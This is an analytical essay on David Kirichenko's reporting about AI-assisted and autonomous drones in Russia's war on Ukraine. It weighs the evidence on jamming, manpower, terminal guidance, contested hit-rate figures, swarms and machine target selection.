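# David Kirichenko on AI-enabled and autonomous drones in Ukraine

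## Who Kirichenko is and what he says drives the rush to autonomy

David Kirichenko is a Ukrainian-American freelance journalist who writes about drones and artificial intelligence (AI) in the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), an essay for the commentary site AI Frontiers, he writes that drones now cause roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties in the war. For most of the war, human pilots have steered nearly all of these drones remotely. Both armies are trying to shift the pilot's work to software, piece by piece, and much of Kirichenko's writing is about why they are doing so.

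Kirichenko is an associate research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank in London, and has reported on the war since 2022, partly while embedded with Ukrainian drone units. His articles combine interviews with pilots, commanders and developers with press reports, official statements and Telegram posts. They are good evidence of what individual crews encounter and what the people who fly and build drones believe, but poor evidence of how often anything happens across the whole front, since they don't draw on a systematic sample of crews, and the ones who talk to a journalist may not be typical. His evidence on Russia is weaker still because it comes from ministers' speeches, bloggers and Ukrainian observers. He also has close ties to the Ukrainian side. According to the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *New frontline report from David Kirichenko* (2026), he regularly delivers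 supplies to military units, and the institute suggests that readers who want to support the work give to Dzyga's Paw, a Ukrainian charity. These ties probably get him into positions that few reporters see, but they may also make him readier to accept what a Ukrainian officer tells him.

Seven texts hold most of what he has written on autonomy:

- *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, in Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, 5 December 2024. This is the fullest statement of the pressures he sees.
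- *Battlefield Drones and the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine*, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, 10 January 2025. His co-author was Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology at the Center for a New American Security. The institute reprinted it a year later in *The Autonomy Papers* (2026).
- *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*, again with Bendett, for West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, 19 February 2025.
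- *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?*, in Lawfare, 8 April 2025.
- The AI Frontiers essay, 27 May 2025.
- *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, 21 August 2025.
- *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, in the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, 19 September 2025.

The seven pieces share sources and text, so they are not independent evidence. A reconnaissance commander from Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade appears in four, and three take their argument about an arms race from the same pilot. Several paragraphs of the April article reappear almost word for word in War Room.

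### What the pilot does and what software can take over

An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot flies it by watching live video from its camera, often to crash it into a target. One radio link usually carries the pilot's commands and another carries the video. Drones that travel farther tend to use satellite signals as well to find their position. Jamming, the main form of electronic warfare against drones, floods these radio frequencies and cuts off the commands, the video or the satellite signal. When the video cuts out, the pilot often loses the drone.

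Engineers can counter jamming by giving the drone a link that jammers cannot reach, as with fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin cable behind them. Or they can make the drone less dependent on its pilot by having software do more of the work. Software can navigate by recognising the terrain below instead of relying on a satellite. It can use machine vision to pick out and follow objects or terrain in the camera's images, for example to mark a truck on the pilot's screen. With terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, it steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually already chosen. It can also coordinate a swarm, a group of drones whose software shares out tasks and adjusts when one fails.

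It can also choose the target, which is a different kind of job from the others. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each target before the attack. A drone that finds, selects and attacks a target with no human decision after launch is a fully autonomous weapon.

Developers treat these as separate products. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, says in the Euromaidan Press article that his company trains visual navigation, detection and tracking, and flight-path planning separately. Kateryna Bondar found the same across the industry in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She also warns that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned, and that the country has no legal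 definition of the word. Kirichenko can be similarly loose. When he writes in War Room of drones that "identify and strike targets with minimal human intervention", he groups detection with terminal guidance, and perhaps with the choice of target too.

### Jamming

Jamming is the best documented of the pressures he names, because his sources are the people who lose drones to it. Russian transmitters drown out Ukrainian pilots' signals by broadcasting on the same frequencies at much higher power. In the December 2024 article, Kirichenko writes that soldiers can lose their signal within a mile of flying, though he does not tie that distance to a unit or a date. Dmytro Lysenko, a pilot with the 109th Territorial Defence Brigade who died at the front in May 2024, told him that at the peak of the fighting for Avdiivka, a city in eastern Ukraine, pilots sometimes had to fly more than 8 kilometres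 around the battlefield and circle back to avoid the jammers, a long detour for a battery-powered aircraft. A commander in the same brigade remembered launching from practically anywhere early in the war, which had since become impossible without strict organisation. Kirichenko also cites a Washington Post report that one Ukrainian brigade lost all its video feeds when Russia opened its offensive in the Kharkiv region in May 2024.

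Pilots can keep control of their drones despite jamming by using frequency hopping, in which the radio link switches quickly from one frequency to another so that the jammer always lags behind. Kirichenko notes that algorithms can learn to predict the pattern of the hops and disrupt them, so this countermeasure may not work for long.

Another approach to the problem is to put software on the drone, which then needs no link for whatever part of the flight the software handles. Kirichenko watched this with a unit of the 13th Khartiia Brigade and described it in *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The crew launched a strike drone about 20 kilometres from a Russian vehicle. The connection was patchy by the time the drone closed in, but the software kept its lock and the drone dived.

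The people most certain that AI is the solution have a stake in it. Fedir Martynov heads the innovation hub at TAF Drones, a manufacturer that was making 40,000 drones a month in 2024. He told Kirichenko for a CEPA article that year that AI-driven drones "will make electronic warfare helpless in the future". Max Makarchuk leads AI work at Brave1, the government's accelerator for defence technology, and says his organisation is already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, made the milder claim that AI could make attack drones less vulnerable to jamming. All three may be right, but because of their stake in AI, their claims about its value should count for less than the pilots' accounts of the problem.

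Writers other than Kirichenko and his interviewees also cite jamming as a reason for the move to autonomy. Defence journalist David Axe writes in Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) that Ukrainian developers began embracing AI in 2023 because they wanted to defeat Russian jamming. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* cites both jamming and Ukraine's disadvantage in manpower.

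Jamming explains why both armies wanted to get away from an exposed radio link, but not why they would turn to AI, since there were alternatives that kept the pilot. One was the cable, which Russia scaled up first. Another is the mesh network, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. Russia put more effort into mesh networks after losing access to the Starlink satellite service in 2026, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

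### Too few soldiers, too few shells

Ukraine has fewer people to send to the front than Russia and has often been short of artillery ammunition. In the Modern War Institute article, Bendett and Kirichenko argue that the gap in manpower along an 800-mile front leaves the country little choice but to use as much technology as it can. They quote a Ukrainian official who said "We count people" and wanted them kept well away from the fighting. Alex Bornyakov, deputy minister of digital transformation, says much the same in Euromaidan Press, and so does Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief. In an interview with the Associated Press (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, called rapid adoption of AI essential to Ukraine's survival. Officials have reason to make this argument whatever drives their purchases, because it presents a weapons programme as a way to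 save lives. But the shortage is real, and soldiers describe it too.

In the CEPA article, Heorhii Volkov, who commands the Khartiia drone unit, estimates that drones carried out about 70 percent of strikes at the time of the interview, up from about 10 percent two years earlier. Artillery's share had fallen to between 10 and 15 percent. This is one commander's estimate, but it fits Bendett and Kirichenko's account in the Lieber Institute article of drones substituting for missing artillery.

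The shell shortage explains why Ukraine has so many drones, but not why it would remove the pilots, since a piloted drone replaces a shell just as well as an autonomous one. Armies want autonomy because pilots are in danger and hard to replace. Yevhen, a pilot in Volkov's unit, told Kirichenko that Russian drones hunt any vehicle that approaches, so crews walk the last 5 to 7 kilometres to their positions. In October 2024, Russian forces in the Kursk region captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators. Bendett and Kirichenko write that both armies want to keep trained operators out of harm's way.

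It is harder to say how many fewer soldiers an army would need with autonomy. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, which sells drone automation software, says that people can hardly manage 10 to 20 drones at once without automation. Kirichenko goes further and compares 700 autonomous interceptors with the 700 pilots an army would otherwise have to coordinate. But Ukrainian industry concentrated first on terminal guidance, and a drone with terminal guidance generally still has its own pilot. The nearer-term gain is shorter training. Bondar reports for CSIS that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while manual flying takes far longer to master. Kirichenko also cites the military analyst Michael Kofman's caution that machines break and somebody has to repair and redeploy them.

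### The fear of coming second

The arms-race argument comes from a pilot with the call sign Lexus, who serves in Kondor, a special unit of Ukraine's National Guard. When Kirichenko spent time with the unit in 2023, Lexus compared what was coming to the nuclear competition of the Cold War. He had moral doubts about drones that pick their own targets, but he wanted Ukraine to build them because otherwise "adversaries like the Russians might outpace us". He did not expect the Russians to care about the innocent people they killed.

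An argument like this can rest on very little evidence about Russia, since the suspicion that Russia might achieve autonomy first is enough to justify hurrying. In the December 2024 article, Kirichenko cites the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, who had said that AI-powered drones were playing a pivotal role. He also cites Vladimir Putin's plan to raise drone production nearly tenfold, to about 1.4 million in 2024, and concludes that Russia means to take operators "out of the equation entirely". A month later, writing with Bendett for the Modern War Institute, he was more careful. They noted that Belousov had not elaborated, and wrote that Russian military AI probably served mainly to analyse data and speed up decisions. They thought Russian talk of flying robots that select their own targets more likely referred to terminal guidance after an operator had approved the strike. The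 later reading seems the better one for that period. It weakens the factual case for fearing that Russia will achieve autonomy first, though that fear can still motivate the rush.

Kirichenko's Ukrainian sources disagree about whether Russia or Ukraine leads. Volkov saw "rough parity". Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, thought Russia was investing seriously and that AI's direct effect on the battlefield would stay minimal for Ukraine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the drone-software company The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the Russians were about a year behind. Zaluzhnyi gave the race a date, 2027. Even if nobody can measure the rivalry, it is real in the sense that soldiers who hear these assessments have no safe basis for slowing down.

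### Cheap parts and foreign customers

Guidance software could move from the laboratory to the battlefield because it cost far less than a missile. Lexus's team was adding AI to its FPV drones for as little as $100 to $200 each. Makarchuk put a simple targeting system at about $150. Lyuba Shipovich, chief executive of the Ukrainian group Dignitas, told Kirichenko it could cost as little as 1,000 hryvnia, or about $25. The range suggests that they were not all pricing the same thing. Zaluzhnyi attributes the low cost of Ukraine's drones to commercial components and open-source software, which volunteers can buy or download.

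Low cost makes the software easier to adopt, but it doesn't explain why an army would want it. Cheap basic drones can even work against the software. Kirichenko reports in Euromaidan Press that when an attachment costs too much, pilots often decide to buy another drone instead. Supply is also insecure. Bondar lists China's ban on selling key drone and electronic components to Ukraine among the forces shaping the industry.

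Kirichenko says foreign companies are also pushing Ukraine toward autonomy. Martynov said that American firms had asked him about testing armed drones in the field, and he called Ukraine's battlefield "the proving ground". The US defence company Anduril began selling a new autonomous drone after tests there in October 2024. Two months later the German firm Helsing announced that the first few hundred of almost 4,000 AI-equipped drones were about to go to the Ukrainian front. Bendett and Kirichenko write that companies now want to advertise their products as "battle-tested in Ukraine". This is good evidence of what the companies want, but thin evidence that they speed up Ukraine's move toward autonomy. Kirichenko gives no example of a unit that changed what it flew to suit a foreign firm, and Martynov, his main source here, benefits if foreign firms believe him.

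### Bondar's account

Bondar, by contrast, writes in her CSIS report that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. She calls this an existential necessity for a country that Russia outnumbers. Jamming matters in her account, but as one of several weaknesses of remote control, alongside fatigue, stress and the limited amount of information a person can absorb. She adds that no written strategy sets out the aim, but that officials and manufacturers repeatedly described it to her.

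Kirichenko's and Bondar's accounts differ partly because they interviewed different people. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who think about the size of an army and what to buy for it. She is also a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, as Scott Nover notes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Kirichenko spoke with pilots, who think about more immediate problems, such as losing the link to a drone. By May 2025 he was quoting Bondar's argument about manpower in AI Frontiers, so his later articles are not independent support for it.

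Comparing Russia with Ukraine offers a rough test of these explanations. Russia has more soldiers, yet the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates both countries' growing interest in machine vision to the same period, from at least mid-2023. A shortage of soldiers that mostly affects Ukraine cannot easily explain that, whereas jamming can, because both armies suffer from it, and so can each side's fear of the other. Bondar's explanation better explains the larger ambition of removing soldiers from the battlefield, since terminal guidance or a fiber-optic cable could be enough if jamming were the only problem.

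## How software guides the last stretch of a strike, and how well it works

The pilot of an FPV drone can lose the video just before the drone hits a vehicle. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over that last stretch. Kollen Post explains in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the pilot clicks on an object in the video while the link still works, and the drone heads for it even if interference then cuts the connection. The software finds the same object in each new frame and corrects the drone's course towards it. Post compares this to the focus tracking in a digital camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a line of trees can make the software lose the target. Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, says that its newer software recognises the target itself and can follow it through shade. Bondar reported for CSIS in March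 2025 that the distance at which drones recognise a target in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average.

The pilot still chooses the target and when to hand over to the software. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Bendett and Kirichenko's Lieber Institute article insists that a person identifies the target before the software strikes it. The crew can override the software while the link lasts. Once it drops, nobody can call the drone back, so the pilot can't correct a decision made from a grainy picture. Mex, a pilot in the 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, described to Reuters in November 2025 a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, saying, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

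### Prices and training data

Kirichenko collected estimates for the add-on ranging from $25 to $200 per drone. Post gives roughly $70 for The Fourth Law's module in autumn 2025, while The Strategist gives $150 for the cheapest version in August 2026.

Even so, some pilots find AI drones expensive. Dmytro, of the 413th Separate Battalion of Unmanned Systems, told Kirichenko that his unit rarely saw them because advanced chips and extra cameras cost so much. "I'd rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI," he said in *Ukraine Could Become the AI Drone War* (National Security Journal, 2025). A $150 module can't triple the price of a drone that costs several hundred dollars, so Dmytro was probably counting other parts too, such as a camera good enough for the software to use.

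Martynov told Kirichenko in 2024 that the main bottleneck was getting enough training data, more than the algorithm. A machine-vision model learns what a tank looks like from examples, and a tank that is moving or half hidden by trees looks quite different from one parked in the open. Developers can download open-source vision software, but not footage of every vehicle on this front in every season. Roy Gardiner, a weapons researcher who works from open sources, similarly told Kirichenko that terminal guidance has been slow to arrive because vehicles come in too many silhouettes.

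Ukraine has more than enough footage by volume. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a non-profit that gathers the video feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours (about 228 years) of video since 2022. Kirichenko cites the archive in both the Lieber Institute article and War Room as a sign that Ukraine has plenty of data. But before the video can be used for training, somebody has to find the useful seconds and label what they contain. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published by Euromaidan Press in spring 2026, cites experts who call this one of the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of the footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that models trained on footage of Russian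 tanks in fields still miss a lot that people can see. Martynov's diagnosis looks right but incomplete. Ukraine is short of good, labelled pictures, and better data won't help much if the drone carries a poor camera.

### The 80 percent figure

Kirichenko's best-known number, a hit rate of about 80 percent for FPV drones with AI, began as a forecast. In the December 2024 Lawfare article, Makarchuk told him that most units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50 percent of the time, and novices as little as 10 percent. Makarchuk projected that AI could raise the rate to around 80 percent. The forecast was already some months old. In *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*, Scott Nover attributes the same numbers to an interview Makarchuk gave Reuters. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* dates the 30 to 50 percent to the summer of 2024, though it credits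 an unnamed official.

In February 2025, Bendett and Kirichenko reported the forecast improvement as already achieved, writing for the Lieber Institute that, "according to the latest estimates", AI had raised Ukraine's strike rate from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. They didn't say who had made the estimates, for which units or over what period. In War Room that August, Kirichenko dropped the reference to estimates and wrote that AI "has already boosted" accuracy by that amount. Neither article describes a trial or gives a count of launches and hits. The before and after figures both match Makarchuk's, so the most likely explanation is that his projection was repeated without the word "could".

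The claim can't have been true of Ukraine's drones in general in early 2025. Bondar reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The AI-enhanced drones were therefore about half a percent of the total. If ordinary drones hit 40 percent of the time and those 10,000 hit 80 percent of the time, the average would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Volunteers and individual units also fitted modules that this count may leave out, but even if one drone in ten had carried working guidance, the average would have reached only 44 percent. A month after the War Room article, Kirichenko reported in Euromaidan Press that, according to Makarchuk, the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling.

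A narrower claim, that drones with guidance software hit their targets about 80 percent of the time, has more support. Based on her interviews for CSIS, Bondar estimated that the software raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the hit rate of one brigade using his products had risen from 20 to 80 percent, but he called the results preliminary. Developers made a similar claim to the technology journalist David Hambling, whose Forbes report Euromaidan Press summarised in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025).

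Still, these estimates come from people who make or buy the systems, and they may not measure the same thing. Bondar's figure is for autonomous navigation, a broader function than terminal guidance, and she notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on a particular point. The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. Hambling reports that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If half are lost and the software brings 80 percent of the rest to their targets, the rate per launch is 40 percent, which is within Makarchuk's range for drones without AI.

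Hit rates also vary widely between crews before any software is added. The figure in the title of Maksym Butchenko's *65% of our drones hit the enemy* (2024) comes from the Third Assault Brigade and is well above Makarchuk's range for most units. Comparing a good brigade that has AI with an average one that doesn't would mistake the pilots' skill for an effect of the software. "Michael", who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, told Hambling that a skilled pilot with a properly configured drone could reach 80 percent without AI guidance. His unit had tried the guidance a couple of times, and he called the results "quite inconclusive" because the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

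### What a better hit rate would save

Small increases in the hit rate can save a lot of drones. If every launch has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by that chance. The table adds a rough cost, using the $350 that the Kyiv Independent gives as a low price for a radio-controlled FPV drone and Makarchuk's $150 for the guidance.

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Cost per hit at $350 a drone | Cost per hit at $500 a drone, with guidance |
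|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| 30% | 3.3 | $1,170 | $1,670 |
| 50% | 2 | $700 | $1,000 |
| 65% | 1.5 | $540 | $770 |
| 80% | 1.25 | $440 | $625 |

Bondar writes that one or two AI-enabled drones per target can often achieve what used to take eight or nine drones. Eight or nine drones per hit implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, close to what Makarchuk said of novices and within Bondar's starting range of 10 to 20 percent. Her two figures are therefore consistent, but they may be the same estimate in two forms, and they describe close to the best case for the software. For a crew already hitting 30 to 50 percent of the time, reaching 80 percent would save about one to two drones per hit.

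Whether guidance pays for itself depends on the crew's hit rate without it. At these prices, guidance makes a drone 43 percent more expensive, so the hit rate has to reach 1.43 times its old value to break even. A novice who goes from 10 to 15 percent more than breaks even. A crew at 50 percent needs to reach about 71 percent. A crew at 65 percent would need 93 percent, so if guidance raised its rate only to 80 percent, each hit would cost more than before. Dmytro's preference for three plain drones over one AI model also holds up if the AI model really costs three times as much, because three drones at 30 percent average 0.9 hits and one at 80 percent averages 0.8.

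These calculations leave out the crew's time and the danger of staying in position for another launch. They also treat failures as independent, but a jammer near the target may defeat the second and third drones as it did the first, so three ordinary drones may be no better than one against a target like Mex's tank.

### The 2024 setback and what soldiers reported in 2025

Sakharchuk of Twist Robotics dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine to March 2024. He told Kirichenko that interest had fallen sharply by June. By his account, a company had flooded the market with cheap do-it-yourself kits and no training, units configured them badly, and soldiers concluded that guidance didn't work. Kirichenko adds that few who had paid for a disappointing upgrade wanted to pay again. Sakharchuk sells a rival product, and it suits him and the rest of the industry to blame one supplier.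 Oleksii Babenko, the chief executive of the manufacturer Vyriy Drone, pointed to the technology itself. "Machine vision isn't developing as fast as we'd expected," he said, according to Hambling. The government still ordered a first batch of 3,000 drones with machine vision in November 2024.

Kirichenko's September 2025 article in Euromaidan Press is his most sceptical, and his most useful on this question because it relies on people who had used the systems. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Volkov, the Khartiia drone commander, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. During one operation in the Kharkiv region, his crews switched the AI on only after the first drone had hit. He said it was most useful when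 the target was already burning and easy to see. These accounts describe software that falls far short of raising a novice to the level of an expert, though Volkov's brigade had shown Kirichenko a successful long-range strike with a software lock.

Shipovich told Kirichenko that the technology did work against fixed, valuable targets such as radars, air defences and jamming stations, typically 40 to 120 kilometres away. Such targets don't move, and there is less risk of hitting one's own side. She said crews generally avoided AI targeting near the front line.

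Kirichenko's accounts of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases, are inconsistent, as are the hit rates he gives. In the National Security Journal that July, he wrote that AI "most likely" helped the drones find the aircraft's weak points. In War Room he stated this as fact. In September he quoted Shipovich saying that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported the operators, and made no decisions about targets. The War Room article may have been written well before it appeared, which could explain some of the inconsistency. Still, someone who read only that article would get a much more favourable view of the AI than Kirichenko's own reporting supports.

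### The cable as a rival

Goncharuk, the former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, thought that Ukrainian industry had picked the harder solution. He told Kirichenko that Russia "took a simpler approach" by attaching optical fibre to its drones and scaling that up, which proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting". With a fibre-optic drone, the pilot identifies the target and can tell a puddle from a truck. Russia began fielding these drones in 2024 and, Kirichenko writes, eventually used them to retake most of the land that Ukraine had seized in the Kursk region. He also cites the Institute for the Study of War, which found that both armies struggled to field machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones.

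Goncharuk's judgement seems sound for the front line of 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't mean the cable will win in the long run. A fibre-optic drone is slower and less manoeuvrable, and its range is limited by the length of its spool. According to the Kyiv Independent, a 50-kilometre spool that used to cost around $300 now costs around $2,500, about seven times as much as a cheap radio-controlled drone. The increase hurts Russia more because it depends more on the cable. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* lists as a myth the idea that fibre-optic drones will soon replace radio-controlled ones.

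### Supply roads in 2026

In 2026 AI-assisted drones had their clearest success so far, well behind the front. In *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia*, written for The Strategist and reprinted by Open Forum, Kirichenko describes Ukrainian strikes on depots, command posts, radars and supply traffic roughly 30 to 200 kilometres behind the line. Some of these strikes used the Hornet, a drone with AI-assisted targeting. The Kyiv Independent reports that it costs $5,000 and has a range of up to 200 kilometres.

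AI targeting is well suited to the occupied highways between Russia and Crimea. In *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*, published by Forbes on 27 May 2026, Kirichenko writes that the software can still struggle on forested fronts such as Kharkiv, whereas trucks on an open road are exposed to both pilots and software. The open-source analyst Clément Molin had counted more than 125 strikes along the corridor, and the monitoring group Oko Gora had documented more than 60 burned trucks and fuel tankers on two highways in three weeks.

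The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the strikes were limiting Russia's ability to move troops and supplies, as Gwara Media reported in *Ukrainian mid-range, frontline drone attacks limit Russian logistics*. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that Russian electronic warfare had not kept pace with Ukraine's drones. Ryan O'Leary, an American who led a volunteer unit in Ukraine, welcomed the campaign but worried that it would mean little without advances on the ground, according to the newsletter Events in Ukraine.

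The campaign has hurt Russian logistics, but it is much harder to say how much of that is due to AI. Gardiner credits the Hornet's resistance to jamming to Starlink as well as to its autonomy, and a satellite link, like the cable, keeps a pilot connected to the drone. Ukraine has also been launching far more of these drones. Kyle Glen, another open-source analyst, first assumed that a reconnaissance drone was guiding the Hornets to their targets, but later thought a simpler explanation was that Ukraine was sending enough Hornets to find trucks along the road. Michael Kofman told Kirichenko, for *Ukraine's Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz*, that Ukraine was carrying out more strikes and organising them better. Counts of burned trucks do not give a hit rate, because nobody publishes the number of launches that missed.

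David Axe is more confident. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he argues that AI terminal guidance, which spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026, has largely solved the jamming problem that left one foreign volunteer disillusioned in early 2025. This is compatible with the Unmanned Systems Forces officer's complaint about missed tanks, because following a vehicle that a pilot has marked is easier than finding one, and could become routine while finding one remained unreliable. Adoption has grown since it collapsed in 2024. Tsvok, of the defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of units fly The Fourth Law's drone. Adoption doesn't prove that the guidance works, but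 pilots abandoned it within three months in 2024 and would probably have done so again if it were still as bad.

None of this replaces a measurement. Azhnyuk, one of the industry's most enthusiastic promoters, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he also told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks, like those for large language models, to measure how AI drones perform in battle. A useful benchmark would count every launch, including drones that jammers bring down on the way, and define a hit in advance. It would compare crews of similar skill with and without the software, and report results for forests and open roads separately, since a test on a highway would make almost any system look good. Some of the evidence may already exist. Dmitriev says that OCHI's footage helps train models to assess how effective weapons are.

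## Swarms and machine-chosen targets: how far autonomy has gone

Terminal guidance begins after a pilot has chosen a target. The next step in autonomy is for software to look for targets itself. Ukraine already does this on a large scale, but the software mostly analyzes video streamed back from drones and does not run on board the attack drones.

### Finding targets for people to approve

Ukraine's armed forces share maps, sensor data and drone footage through a battlefield management system called Delta. Its video tool, Vezha, lets many people study the same footage, and an AI system called Avengers marks possible targets in it. The Institute for the Study of War says another part of Delta passes the targets to strike units. Marking a target doesn't automatically launch a strike, and the defence ministry's rules require a person to verify the target before an attack.

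Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist in August 2026 that the AI in Vezha detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target. He didn't describe a test. Finding 70 percent of the vehicles that a human analyst can see is much easier than finding 70 percent of the vehicles that are there, so the figure's significance depends on which he meant. The figure also leaves out false alarms. Software could detect most tanks while also marking many other objects as tanks, which would waste the time of whoever had to check the marks.

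Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, gave Euromaidan Press a similar-sounding figure, saying that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. The percentages he showed measure the model's confidence in each label, not how many vehicles it finds, and that confidence can be high even when the label is wrong.

Mistakes do less harm at this stage than on an attacking drone, because people are watching the same footage. The reconnaissance commander from the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, whom Kirichenko often quotes, told him and Bendett that AI could be better than people at detection and surveillance, because people tire or lack experience. He did not want it deciding whom to kill. In 2025, Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, also thought AI was most useful for sorting through huge amounts of data, Kirichenko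 reported in Euromaidan Press. Budanov said true AI weapons were still limited and expected real combat robots within a decade.

### Swarms

Kirichenko's main example of a swarm is Styx, a system made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer. His December 2024 article describes Styx as coordinating reconnaissance and strike drones in the air and on the ground. Each drone plans its own actions while predicting what the others will do, so the group can divide a job without a pilot for every drone.

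Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, says that people can handle at most 10 to 20 drones unaided, while AI could handle hundreds. Kirichenko later wrote that human pilots struggle with more than five. Neither cites a test for these limits, and Kupriienko sells the automation. Still, the case for automation is convincing for FPV drones, because a pilot steering one drone by its video can't steer another at the same time.

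The same article describes larger groups on long-range raids, citing a Ukrainian official who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The official said that attacks on refineries and military sites deep inside Russia sometimes involved swarms of up to 20 drones. Some headed for the target while others distracted or disabled air defences, and AI identified threats and planned routes under human oversight. The drones may not have been very independent, because planners can give each one a role before take-off, and the official didn't say whether the software reassigned a drone's role when air defences shot it down. If it didn't, "swarm" is too strong a word for what were coordinated raids with some automatic navigation.

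In September 2025, Kirichenko reported more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software. These fit the word "swarm" better, because the software let the drones decide which would strike first and adapt if one failed. The groups were probably small, since Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025), published the same month, describes a swarm of three. Both accounts concern the order and timing of an attack, and neither describes software choosing the target.

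A hundred missions with three drones each come to about 300 flights. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of a single model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. In December 2024, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, forecast that the next year might bring the first real swarms, "though not on a massive scale". His forecast was about right, and Kupriienko's claim to Kirichenko that swarming was already "the current big thing" was premature.

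Russian companies have also promised more than they delivered. Kronshtadt, a drone manufacturer, has promoted swarms since 2021, including a large drone that would command up to ten small ones. CSIS found no public evidence that the company had fielded any of this, and the Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had not seen it either. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

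### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and launched them at bombers on several airfields. Kirichenko has given two conflicting accounts of the drones' AI. In War Room he wrote, without naming a source, that the AI helped hit the aircraft's weak spots, but Shipovich told him that the AI chose no targets.

Shipovich's account is better supported, if only because it comes from a named person in the field. But she may not have been involved in the operation, and her account doesn't rule out machine vision. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia later put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to make them look less like the images loaded into a drone. This shows that Russia feared such software, but not that the Spiderweb drones carried it. Software may have helped some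 operators hit a fuel tank or a wing, which would make the War Room sentence partly right. But people had picked the airfields and the bombers in advance, so Spiderweb is not an example of machines choosing targets.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

In the Lieber Institute article, Bendett and Kirichenko write that Ukraine said in 2023 it was already deploying drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight. They don't name the drone or the unit, or say how many attacks there were, so the claim is weak evidence that Ukraine has used fully autonomous weapons.

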